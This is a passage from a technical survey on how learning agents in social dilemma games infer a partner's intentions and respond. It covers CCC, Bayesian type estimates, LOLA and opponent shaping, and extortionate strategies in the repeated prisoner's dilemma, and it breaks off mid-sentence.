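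If choosing the fair die counts as cooperation, an amTFT agent counts the difference in expected winnings against a roller that picks the selfish die. That difference is $3.33 − $2.67, or about 67 cents, however the die lands. A CCC agent looks only at the money it receives. Suppose it sets its threshold at $1 per round, halfway between the $1.33 it expects from a fair roller and the 67 cents it expects from a selfish one. After one round it misjudges a fair roller one time in three, but the error rate falls to 14 per cent after nine rounds and 4 per cent after 25.

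People judge a partner at least partly by the outcome, even when they can see the partner's intention. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player divided money by choosing and rolling one of three dice, which were likely to produce a selfish, fair or generous split. The second player could then add to or subtract from the roller's winnings at no cost. Of 30 people, 11 responded to the outcome alone, 14 responded to both the outcome and the choice of die, and none responded to the choice alone. The other five always added the maximum. On average, a selfish outcome lowered the second player's adjustment by $4.29 compared with a fair outcome, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 compared with choosing the fair die.

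Part of this effect came from people wanting to even out the money. When the roller had no choice of die, a selfish outcome still lowered the response by $2.17. But that is only about half the effect, so people also held rollers responsible for bad luck when the rollers had some control over the result.

How people judge a partner depends on how they can respond. When Martin and Cushman's subjects could reward or punish the roller, 14 of 31 took account of the die and 14 of 31 took account of the outcome. When they could instead stay with the roller for another round or switch to a new one, 24 of 31 took account of the die and only 8 took account of the outcome. *To Punish or to Leave* explains the difference by the purpose of each response. Punishing harm, even accidental harm, may teach someone to be more careful, while the decision to leave depends on the partner's future behavior, which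 the partner's choices predict better than their luck. This explanation fits the results but isn't the only possible one, and in this game punishing a roller who picked the fair die would teach the wrong lesson, because the roller had already made the best choice available.

People give intentions more weight in repeated games. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one move in eight was switched to the opposite of what the player chose. When players could see both their partner's intended and actual moves and the two differed, they responded to the intended move 82 per cent of the time. Seeing intentions also restored most of the cooperation lost to errors. When cooperating gave the partner four times what the player gave up, people cooperated in 78 per cent of moves if there were no errors, 59 per cent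 if there were errors and intentions were hidden, and 75 per cent if there were errors and intentions were visible.

When Rand and colleagues hid intentions, more people used strategies based on several past rounds, probably to infer the partner's intentions from a series of moves. CCC similarly judges a partner from a series of rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite the experiment with three dice as evidence that people rely on consequences more than they should, but the later experiments suggest that this depends on whether people are punishing a stranger once or deciding how to treat a partner they will meet again.

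### Which evidence to use

CCC suits long games with frequent, fairly steady rewards and no lasting damage. Unlike amTFT, it also works when the partner's actions are hidden. It is simple to run during play, though the designer must still know the partner's rewards to train πC. If the agent can see the partner's actions and predict their effects, amTFT is better for short games and for rare, heavy losses, because it can respond before the harm occurs. Where both would work, as in ordinary Pong, CCC takes less computation.

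A CCC agent would blame its partner for a poor catch even in a season when fish are scarce for both players. For changes that affect both players, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing their rewards, since a shortage that reduces both rewards by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. The agent would then have to see its partner's rewards, and the comparison can mislead when the players earn at different rates, as Demir and colleagues' unequal agents show.

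Peysakhovich and Lerer expect that good agents will have to combine both kinds of evidence. One way is to treat each action as an unreliable sign of what the partner wants, as *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) does. Its agent accounts for how often actions go wrong, so the likelier an accident is, the less a single hostile act changes the agent's opinion of the partner. The same reasoning could apply to rewards. In the dice game, an agent that sees only the money and starts at even odds should put the chance that the roller is selfish at two in three after one selfish split and eight in nine after three in a row. Such calculations help little in a short game where actions are hidden and losses are rare, because the agent will usually receive the same rewards with a defector as with a cooperator.

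## Learning to estimate a partner's type

An amTFT agent clears its tally after every punishment, and a CCC agent keeps only an average of its own rewards. Neither estimates its partner's goals. An agent can instead keep a running estimate of its partner's type and choose its policy accordingly, so it can use what it learned from earlier incidents. To do this, it needs some idea of how each type tends to behave, either from its designers or from experience with earlier partners.

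### Updating beliefs about three types

Take the earlier example in which a partner can Share, Take or Wreck. Suppose the agent starts by considering the three types equally likely and expects them to act with these probabilities:

| Partner's type | Share | Take | Wreck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Selfish | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Malicious | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

After each of the partner's actions, the agent updates its beliefs using Bayes' rule. It multiplies its belief in each type by the probability that this type would have acted that way, then divides the three results by their total so that they add up to 1. If the partner takes, the three results are in the ratio 0.09 to 0.80 to 0.40, and dividing these numbers by their sum, 1.29, gives the second row below.

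| What the partner has done | Cooperative | Selfish | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Take | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Take, Wreck | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Take, Wreck, then three Shares | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

After the Take, the partner is unlikely to be cooperative, but the chance that it is malicious has barely changed, because malicious partners often take too. Only the Wreck distinguishes a selfish partner from a malicious one.

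The agent should weigh all three types by their probabilities, not act only on the most likely one. Suppose it can leave for 0 points and cares only about the next round, in which it gets 3 points from a Share, 0 from a Take and −5 from a Wreck. Staying is worth 2.65 points on average with a cooperative partner, 0.20 with a selfish one and −2.20 with a malicious one. After a single Take, the weighted average for staying is −0.37, so the agent should leave, even though the partner is most likely selfish and staying with a selfish partner is slightly better than leaving.

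A long record makes the beliefs slow to change, much as it did for CCC's average. If the partner shares 20 times and then wrecks every round, the agent still rates it as probably cooperative after 11 Wrecks in a row. The calculation assumes that a partner's type never changes, so the agent has to treat the Wrecks as an unlikely run of accidents. If the calculation allows a 1 per cent chance in each round that the partner switches to a type picked at random, two Wrecks raise the probability of malice to about 0.9.

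The last row of the table shows that the agent can also be fooled by a malicious partner that is waiting for a bigger opportunity, like the one described earlier. Such a partner would share every time, but the agent assumes that a malicious partner has only a one in a thousand chance of sharing three times in a row, so three Shares restore most of the agent's trust.

### A scale instead of three types

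Damer and Gini's agent estimates its opponent's attitude, the weight w, as any number from −1 to 1. In each new game, it sees both players' payoffs and then the opponent's choice. Because the players choose simultaneously, the opponent's choice also depends on what it expects the agent to do. The agent therefore has to estimate the opponent's attitude together with the opponent's estimate of the agent's attitude and, if the game has several Nash equilibria, which one the opponent plays.

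No simple formula gives the answer, so Damer and Gini use a particle filter. The agent keeps 400 guesses, called particles, each with a value for all three unknowns. All the guesses start with equal weight. After each move by the opponent, the agent multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of that move under that guess, so poor guesses soon have almost no weight. When the weight is so concentrated that the set is worth fewer than 200 equally weighted guesses, the agent draws a new set, favouring the guesses with the most weight and varying them slightly at random. This lets it search near the values that have best predicted the opponent's moves so far.

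The agent then sets its own attitude 0.1 above its estimate of the opponent's, but never below 0 or above 1. Two such agents that start out selfish raise each other's attitudes step by step until both cooperate fully. Against an opponent that stays selfish, the agent's attitude settles near 0.1, so it gives up a point only if the opponent gains more than ten.

An accurate estimate may make little difference without such a rule. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) uses a particle filter to estimate four traits of a partner: its bias towards cooperation, how strongly it reciprocates, how consistently it acts and how much weight it gives the agent's outcomes. Learning that the partner was cooperative raised the agent's cooperation only modestly. Agents that gave little weight to others mostly failed to cooperate even after identifying a cooperative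 partner.

### Partners that change

Damer and Gini also tested opponents whose attitudes and expectations changed over time. Gradual change had a limited effect on the agent's predictions. When these values typically drifted by 0.5 per game, a quarter of the attitude scale, the agent still predicted as well as if it had picked the correct action from sixteen options 55 per cent of the time. Sudden change was much harder to follow. If the opponent had more than a 5 per cent chance per game of switching to entirely new values, the agent learned nothing useful about it. At 25 per cent, the opponent switched every four games on average.

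Other methods assume that an opponent switches between a few fixed strategies. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes two of them, MDP-CL and BPR+. MDP-CL learns one model of the opponent, later learns another from newer moves, and compares them. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it discards both and starts again by acting at random. BPR+ treats a drop in its own performance as the sign of a switch, and it stores its models so that it can reuse one if the opponent returns to an old strategy.

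*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) points out that BPR+ needs regular rewards and play divided into episodes. Its own method instead tracks how badly the assumed strategy predicts the opponent's actions. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) covers opponents that are also trying to detect the agent's strategy. Its method can also learn a response to a previously unseen strategy, but it handles only two players.

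Acting at random is risky in a social dilemma because it means defecting some of the time, and an unforgiving partner may then never cooperate again. Many methods for estimating a partner's type also look for the most profitable reply to the partner's current strategy, which means exploiting a partner that cooperates unconditionally.

### Telling accidents from intentions

An agent can mistake a partner's accidental move for a change of type. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player's chosen move flips to the opposite with probability ε. The agent cannot see its partner's intention, so it treats the move it sees as unreliable evidence of that intention. When judging from a single defection, it considers an accident more likely than a deliberate choice only if it was already more than 1 − ε sure that the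 partner meant to cooperate. With ε = 0.1, an agent that was 95 per cent sure is still 68 per cent sure after seeing a defection, while one that was 80 per cent sure drops to 31 per cent.

Against tit-for-tat, this agent did better than one that made no allowance for errors, although the difference nearly vanished at the highest noise level. The gain may be small, since both agents averaged 2.57 points per round at 10 per cent noise in the shorter runs that Mahadew and Shock used to choose the agents' settings. They had also given this agent the true error rate, which the other agent lacked.

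The agent chose its moves partly for what they would reveal about its partner. Early in a game with tit-for-tat, it learned more by cooperating than by defecting, so testing a partner does not always require provoking it. When Mahadew and Shock stopped the agent from considering what its moves would reveal, mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat stayed below 20 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for the full agent at 10 per cent noise.

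Two of these agents playing each other cooperated well at 5 per cent noise, but their rate of mutual cooperation collapsed to about 25 per cent as noise rose from 10 to 15 per cent. They recognised accidents no less well than before, and over five rounds at 15 per cent noise, an agent could still tell consistently cooperative intentions from consistently hostile ones about 97 per cent of the time. But each sometimes retaliated after an accident, and the other correctly saw the retaliation as intended. From what it had learned, an agent at 15 per cent noise estimated only a 26 per cent chance that its partner would keep intending to cooperate for five rounds, down from 61 per cent at 10 per cent noise.

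Better inference did not make the agent more cooperative either. When there was any noise, it learned to exploit Pavlov, which cooperates only after both players have made the same move. If the agent always defects, Pavlov alternates between cooperating and defecting. In Mahadew and Shock's game, exploiting a cooperator earns 5 points and mutual defection earns 1. The agent therefore averages 3 points, the same as it would get from mutual cooperation, while Pavlov averages half a point.

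### A network that detects cooperation

Damer and Gini's agent knows the payoffs of every option its opponent rejected. But in a game like Gathering, an agent sees only images of the map, and cooperation takes place over many steps. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues train a neural network to recognise cooperation. Their method has three stages before play and two during play.

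1. Train a cooperative policy and a defecting policy for each player by changing how much weight the training gives to the other player's reward.
2. Mix them. A policy with cooperation degree c picks each action with probability c × πC + (1 − c) × πD. For example, if πC fires the beam 2 per cent of the time in some situation and πD fires it 30 per cent of the time, the policy with c = 0.5 fires it 16 per cent of the time.
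3. Train a detector on sequences of images from games with a partner that follows either πC, labelled 1, or πD, labelled 0.
4. During play, feed the detector the most recent images and smooth its readings.
5. Reply with the mixture whose degree is slightly above the smoothed estimate.

The detector is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence in order and retains information from earlier steps. It outputs the probability that the partner is following πC. Its training data included no mixed policies, yet its output rose almost linearly with the partner's true degree of cooperation. The output also depended on the agent's own policy, so Wang and colleagues fitted a separate correction for each one. The degrees only rank policies, so a partner with c = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with c = 0.3, but not necessarily twice as cooperative.

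Smoothing keeps the agent from overreacting to one bad reading. Each new estimate is

(1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest reading

In Gathering, α was 0.02. If a partner switched from full cooperation to full defection, the agent's estimate would take 35 steps to fall from 1 to below 0.5, even if the detector's output changed immediately. In practice it would take longer, because the detector uses the last 50 images and most of these would at first show the old behaviour.

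### Apple-Pear and Gathering

Wang and colleagues designed the Apple-Pear game to be simple, with one apple and one pear on a small grid. The blue player gets 1 point for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, and the red player gets the reverse. A player loses 0.01 points with each move. A cooperator collects only its favourite fruit, while a defector collects both if they are close enough that the extra points outweigh the penalty for moving.

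Wang and colleagues weighted both players' rewards equally for the cooperative policy, and for the defecting policy they weighted the player's own reward three times as heavily as the other's. The defecting player is not purely selfish, but it still takes the other's fruit because it gains 0.5 points and counts the other's loss of 1 point as only 0.33. They avoided more extreme weights because a player that gave its own reward no weight would stop collecting fruit, leaving the other player to learn from a useless partner. In Gathering, the defecting policy gave the other's reward no weight, and the cooperative policy gave it half the weight of the player's own.

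Two agents using the full method reached complete cooperation in both games, even when both began by defecting. In Apple-Pear this took only a few episodes. Cooperators and defectors both take their favourite fruit when they are near it, so a defector often looks cooperative and the other agent cooperates in return. This misreading did no harm when both agents were ready to cooperate, but it would help a real exploiter. Gathering took longer because the detector there relied mainly on how often the partner fired its beam, and both agents had to stop firing before either looked cooperative.

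Wang and colleagues then used partners that switched between πC and πD on a fixed schedule, every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Gathering. The agent earned more than one that always cooperated, and the two players together earned more than when the agent always defected. When the partner switched quickly, the detector became less accurate, and the partner might change again before the agent had noticed the last change and adjusted.

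The comparison with constant cooperation uses the agent's own reward, while the comparison with constant defection uses the total reward. The partner's schedule ignored what the agent did, so a purely selfish agent would have done best by defecting throughout. The tests therefore show that the agent could follow a partner's behaviour, but not that following it made the partner more cooperative.

The scale also runs only from selfish to cooperative. A malicious partner in Gathering that fired simply to keep the agent from eating would probably score near 0, like an ordinary defector. The agent would then treat it as a selfish partner that might still start cooperating.

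### Imagining the partner's side

Wang and colleagues need the other player's rewards to train their policies. Morri and colleagues avoid this with the method described earlier, Reciprocal Q-Augmentation (RQA), in which the agent estimates what an outcome is worth to its partner by swapping the two players' actions in its own Q function. The model that predicts the partner's response has three parts:

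- An encoder updates a memory after each step from the state and both players' actions.
- An inference function turns that memory into a latent variable, a short list of numbers that summarises how the partner is currently playing. Nobody tells the network what the numbers should mean.
- A conjecture function takes the latent variable, the state and an action the agent is considering, and predicts the partner's action.

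Training improves the model's predictions of the partner's actions and penalizes abrupt changes in the latent variable from one step to the next. As with smoothing, a steadier estimate may be slower to reflect a real change.

Let a be the agent's action, b the partner's action, and b′ the partner's predicted action if the agent chooses a. The agent learns its cooperative and defecting policies from

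Q_C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α × Q(s, b′, a)
Q_D(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) − α × Q(s, b′, a)

The last term in each is the imagined value to the partner. Here is the calculation for one round of the prisoner's dilemma with α = 1.

| Predicted partner | Agent | Agent's value | Imagined partner's value | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
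| Defects | Cooperates | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defects | Defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating gives a higher sum and defecting gives a higher difference, whatever the agent predicts. An agent that used only the sum would therefore keep cooperating with a defector.

To prevent this, the agent keeps the running total described earlier, here called G, and updates it after each step:

G ← max(0, G + value of a cooperative partner's expected action − value of the partner's actual action)

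The agent computes both values with Q_C and uses its own cooperative policy to work out what a cooperative partner would have done. When G passes a threshold, the agent plays its defecting policy for K steps, resets G to zero and returns to cooperation.

The rule resembles amTFT, but G measures what the agent has lost rather than what the partner has gained, because the imagined value to the partner is the same in both terms and cancels out. A malicious partner that hurts itself to hurt the agent would therefore raise G but not amTFT's debit. However, G would also rise if a cooperative partner did the same damage by mistake.

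### Switching against a standard learner

Morri and colleagues tested RQA with a partner that learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Two PPO learners playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma settled into mutual defection. When a PPO learner instead played an RQA agent that always cooperated, it exploited the agent, earning 3.7 points per round while the agent earned 0.7.

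Switching between the two policies changed the outcome. The table shows the total reward of both players in three repeated games. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players get that number. If they differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2.

| Game | Best possible total | Two PPO learners | PPO with a trained RQA agent | PPO with an RQA agent still learning |
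|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

The results in the last column are the most impressive because the agent had no practice beforehand and was learning both of its policies while the partner was learning to exploit it.

Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. Apples again depend on a clean river and are worth 1 point each, while cleaning earns nothing. An agent can zap a nearby partner to put that partner out of action for five rounds. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14 points, a PPO learner and a switching agent earned 16, and a PPO learner and a steady cooperator earned 18. Each pairing had five runs, and the results overlap given their spreads of 5, 2 and 5, so the order is uncertain.

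The result may be weaker because a punished partner can't clean in this game, so the agent suffers too. Over training, the switching agent tried to zap its partner about 60,000 times, compared with 31,000 for the steady cooperator. The PPO learner cleaned more when paired with the switching agent, removing 189 units of dirt instead of 160, but it picked 80 apples instead of 100. Morri and colleagues conclude that switching is less useful where the main difficulty is coordination. A higher total may also hide exploitation, since the steady cooperator could be cleaning for a partner that eats most of the apples.

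RQA works only with two players, partly because an agent with several partners would have to work out which of them to punish. It also has to observe the partner's actions, which rules out games like Fishery. The designer sets the threshold and K by hand, and K stays the same regardless of how large an offence is or whether it is repeated. Morri and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn when to switch and for how long.

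### Working out a partner's goal

Before RQA, *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Denton and colleagues, 2018) presented Self Other-Modeling, a method in which an agent also puts itself in its partner's place, in this case to infer the partner's goal. The agent's policy network takes in the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the partner's goal. To interpret a move by the partner, the agent runs the same network from the partner's position with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess until the network gives the observed move a high probability.

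One test of Self Other-Modeling was a cooperative game in which each player had a secret favourite among three colours of coin. Both players gained from coins in either favourite colour and lost from coins in the third. Agents using the method collected clearly more coins of the partner's colour than of the third. Two rival methods learned to predict the partner's next move and were right about half the time, but their agents collected these two colours equally often, so they had not worked out the partner's favourite from those predictions.

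Inferring the other player's goal also helped agents compete. In a game where two players needed the same scarce ingredients, agents with Self Other-Modeling won 75 to 80 per cent of the time against agents using rival methods. Across three games, they identified the partner's goal in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of episodes. When they succeeded in the coin and ingredient games, they usually did so within five steps. However, the method assumes that the partner acts as the agent would if it had the partner's goal, and it chooses from a known list of goals. Raileanu and colleagues did not use it to estimate how much the partner cares about the agent.

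A network can also learn to interpret other agents without using its own policy as a guide. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained an observer network, ToMnet, to predict how agents would move around a grid. Its character net summarises an agent's past episodes, and its mental state net summarises the current episode so far. A third part combines the two summaries to predict the agent's next action and which object it will eventually take.

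The ToMnet's predictions for simple agents, which acted at random according to fixed probabilities, came close to those from Bayes' rule, although nobody had programmed the rule into it. With agents that had favourite objects, it learned which behaviour was informative. Some of these agents were penalised heavily for walking and tended to take whatever was nearest. If an agent had passed a near object to reach a distant one, the ToMnet confidently predicted that it would seek out the same kind of object again. It predicted that an agent that had taken the nearest object would just take a nearby one next time. The network also sorted some agents into two groups that the researchers had not known about, those that explored by following walls on their left and those that followed walls on their right.

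Rabinowitz and colleagues also moved objects while an agent was not looking. The ToMnet learned that the agent would act on its outdated belief about where the objects were. This ability could help an agent tell whether a partner took someone else's food knowingly or by mistake, since the two cases deserve different responses.

The ToMnet observed the agents from outside, with a full view of the map, and its predictions did not affect them. It also made worse predictions about kinds of agent missing from its training, so an observer trained only on cooperative and selfish partners could well misjudge a malicious one. *ToMCAT* (2025) later gave the same three-part network to agents working in a team so they could predict their teammates' actions.

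### Do networks model their partners unprompted?

Researchers designed all these methods to model others. To test whether ordinary training also produces such models, they can use a probe, a simple program that tries to read a particular fact from the activity inside a trained network. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in an accessible form, though the network may not be using it.

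*Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022) probed the networks of three agents that had to spread out over three landmarks. A probe on the first hidden layer of one agent's network correctly predicted where another agent would end up 55 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on how far the episode had gone. Chance was 33 per cent. A probe on the raw observations did little better than chance, so the network had made the information easier to read. The information was harder to read from the second layer, probably because that layer is closer to the choice of action.

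In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues studied what leads agents to model their partners. Their agents cooked soup with partners that differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve, and could tell the partner which job to do. The agents had memory but no component designed for modelling others. A probe could read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory, more accurately as the episode went on. If the partner changed halfway through, the agent reassigned the jobs and production recovered.

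When the researchers removed the agent's control over the partner's job, its memory held much less information about the partner, even less than the memory of an agent that had trained with only one partner. So the agents learned about their partners when the knowledge could improve their decisions, and meeting many partners was not enough.

In both studies the agents shared a common aim, so they learned a partner's destination or skill, not its motive. A newer experiment by Weis and colleagues used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where interests conflict. Their agents read the whole history of a 100-round game. They played half their training games with another learner and half with a fixed policy drawn at random. Each fixed policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents received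 no label identifying which kind of partner they faced.

Agents trained only against the fixed policies learned to recognise a new one during the game and move towards the best reply to it. With the mixed training, the learners came to cooperate with each other. They ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues either removed the varied partners or told each agent at the start which partner it had. The second result suggests that having to work out the partner's policy during play was important for cooperation. The fixed policies had rules for responding but no aims, and with only two possible moves the agents had no way to tell selfishness from malice.

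## When the partner is learning too

The type estimates described so far assume that a partner's character does not depend on what the agent does. If the partner is learning, its behaviour depends partly on how the agent treated it before, so the agent influences what it is trying to measure.

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability r after its partner has cooperated and never after it has defected. If the partner cooperates in a share q of the rounds, the agent cooperates in a share rq. With these payoffs, a player averages 1 point, plus 3 times the other's rate of cooperation, minus its own rate. The long-run averages are therefore

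agent: 1 + (3 − r)q
partner: 1 + (3r − 1)q

A selfish partner that adjusts q to raise its own reward will cooperate more if r is above 1/3 and less if r is below it. The same partner will become a full cooperator with an agent whose r is 0.9 and a constant defector with one whose r is 0.2, even though its weight w on the agent's reward is 0 in both cases. Allowing for a small chance that the partner changes type at random doesn't solve the problem, because the agent caused the change.

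In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain that an agent influences how other agents learn because its actions help shape the games they learn from. The amTFT teacher in Coins and the RQA agent paired with a PPO learner both used this influence, but they followed switching rules and did not calculate their effect on the partner's learning.

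### Anticipating the partner's next update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, build that effect into the agent's training. Their method, known as LOLA, starts from the naive learner, which changes its policy in whatever direction raises its own expected reward if the partner's policy stays the same. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that determine the two policies, such as the weights of two neural networks. A naive learner increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent increases

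V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂, and Δθ₂ is the step that a naive partner with learning rate η would take next. For a small step, the new value is approximately V₁ + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁. The step itself depends on θ₁, because what the partner learns depends on what the agent does. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ gives the direction in which the agent changes its policy:

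∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is ordinary naive learning. The second multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy by how far the agent can influence that change. (Foerster and colleagues drop one further term, which has nothing to do with steering the partner.)

In the example, θ₁ is r and θ₂ is q. If both are 0.5 and η is 0.1, the first term is −q, or −0.5, so a naive agent learns to reciprocate less. The agent gains 3 − r = 2.5 for each unit of extra cooperation by the partner, and each unit of r adds 3 to the partner's incentive to cooperate, so the second term is 0.1 × 2.5 × 3 = 0.75. The sum is +0.25, so a LOLA agent learns to reciprocate more. If it expected the partner to learn more slowly, with η below about 0.067, the first term would outweigh the second and the agent would move towards defection.

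Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma that gives each player −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Over 50 training runs, two naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and two LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with 81 per cent probability, compared with 21 per cent for the naive learners. A further test mixed the learning rules, including second-order LOLA (last row), which assumes that its partner uses LOLA.

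| Agent | Partner | Agent's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A naive learner does better with a LOLA agent than with another naive learner, but the LOLA agent gains more. In the Coins game, about 80 per cent of the coins that two LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners picked up coins of either colour.

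### What LOLA assumes about the partner

These agents could read their partner's parameters, which a stranger is unlikely to reveal. When Foerster and colleagues made them estimate the parameters from the partner's actions, the share of the coins they collected that were their own colour fell to about 60 per cent. Many different settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour, so the agent can't work out which settings its partner actually has. It also has to guess the partner's learning rule and learning rate, η.

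When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes each agent as accelerating forwards because it expects the other to give way. In a test called the Tandem game, two players choose numbers x and y. The first player's loss is (x + y)² − 2x and the second's is (x + y)² − 2y. Naive learners that start from equal numbers settle at x + y = 1, where each has a loss of zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, two LOLA agents raise their numbers until the sum is about 1.31, where each has a loss of about 0.41.

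Willi, Letcher and colleagues (*COLA*, 2022) looked for a pair of update rules in which each correctly anticipates the other. Using ever higher orders of LOLA doesn't reliably produce such a pair. In the Tandem game with a learning rate of 1, for example, the step roughly doubles with each order, without limit. They instead trained two neural networks to output the players' updates, and penalised any difference between the update one player expected and the update the other made. The resulting rules were stable at learning rates where LOLA was not. In the prisoner's dilemma, they came close to the best combined score at high learning rates, but every method tested defected at low ones.

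However, consistency did not stop the overreaching. Willi and colleagues prove that even consistent agents can move away from a stable outcome like x + y = 1, which contradicts the earlier belief that mismatched assumptions caused the problem. Their method still requires the partner's parameters and payoffs.

Advantage Alignment, a method by Duque and colleagues that *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* describes, works with values instead of parameters. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same state. The agent trains on

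own advantage + βγ × (discounted sum of its own past advantages) × (partner's advantage)

where β sets the strength of the influence. If recent play has gone better than expected for the agent, the product favours actions that help the partner, and if it has gone worse, actions that hurt. That is reciprocity, derived from the aim of steering the partner and not written in by hand. The method copes with partial views of the game and with more than two agents, but the agent needs to estimate what its actions are worth to the others. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets a partner's beliefs instead. It improved behaviour in simple mixed-motive games, but in richer games with hidden roles it was sensitive to the quality of the value estimates.

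### Extortion

An agent that can steer a learner can also take advantage of it. In the opening example, the partner learns to cooperate fully for any r above 1/3. The agent then averages 4 − r and the partner 3r, so the agent earns the most by reciprocating just enough to keep the partner cooperating. The results for r = 0.6 are as follows.

| Partner cooperates | Agent cooperates | Agent's average | Partner's average |
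|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time | 30% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Always | 60% | 3.4 | 1.8 |

In every row, the agent's gain over mutual defection is three times the partner's. The partner can't change this ratio, however it plays and however much it remembers, because the agent always ends up cooperating 0.6 times as often as the partner does. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered a family of such strategies and called them extortionate. Each fixes the ratio of the two gains, called the extortion factor, at 1 or more. Tit-for-tat is the fair case, with a factor of 1.

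Extortion can look forgiving, because an extortionate player may still cooperate half the time after its partner exploits it. By Press and Dyson's formula, a player also enforces a factor of 3 if it cooperates with probability 0.8 after mutual cooperation, 0.5 after only its partner defected, 0.3 after only it defected, and 0 after mutual defection.

A partner that learns only from its own reward has no defence against an extortioner, because cooperating more always raises its reward. Press and Dyson simulated partners that improved their own score in small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5, using payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. In all ten runs shown, the partner ended up always cooperating. The extortioner then scored 3.94 points per round and the partner 1.59, compared with 3 each for mutual cooperation.

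Resisting means accepting 1 point instead of 1.8 in the example, in the hope that the extortioner will offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusing doesn't help if the extortioner never changes its strategy. A CCC agent with the earlier threshold of 2.4 would refuse automatically, because its average would fall towards 1.8 and it would start to defect. An agent that kept its rate of cooperation ten percentage points above its partner's would partly resist. It would end up cooperating 25 per cent of the time and the extortioner 15 per cent, so the agent would average 1.2 points and the extortioner 1.6. Both rules protect the agent by making it less responsive to its own immediate reward.

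People often give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports a laboratory experiment in which people played against computer strategies. When the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, they came to cooperate about as much with extortioners as with generous strategies. More than half the extortioners got a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

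Extortioners do badly with each other, though. If both players follow the r = 0.6 rule, each cooperates 0.6 times as often as the other, which is possible in the long run only if neither cooperates. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) studied what happens when successful strategies spread through a population. Among extortioners, a player that gives in earns more than the extortioners earn from each other, so extortion soon declines in large populations. But extortion also helps a population move away from constant defection. When the researchers removed extortionate strategies from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size.

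### Learning from the partner's past updates

Meulemans and colleagues found the same sequence in learning agents. Their method, COALA-PG, doesn't require access to the partner's parameters or learning rule. The agent plays a long series of games with a partner that updates its policy between games. It remembers the whole series and trains on its total reward across all the games, so it can learn by trial and error that its actions in early games change how the partner plays later.

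The difficulty is that learners usually update from a batch of games played in parallel. With 100 games in the batch, an action in one of them has only a small effect on the partner's update, but that update changes all 100 games that follow. COALA-PG therefore judges an action by

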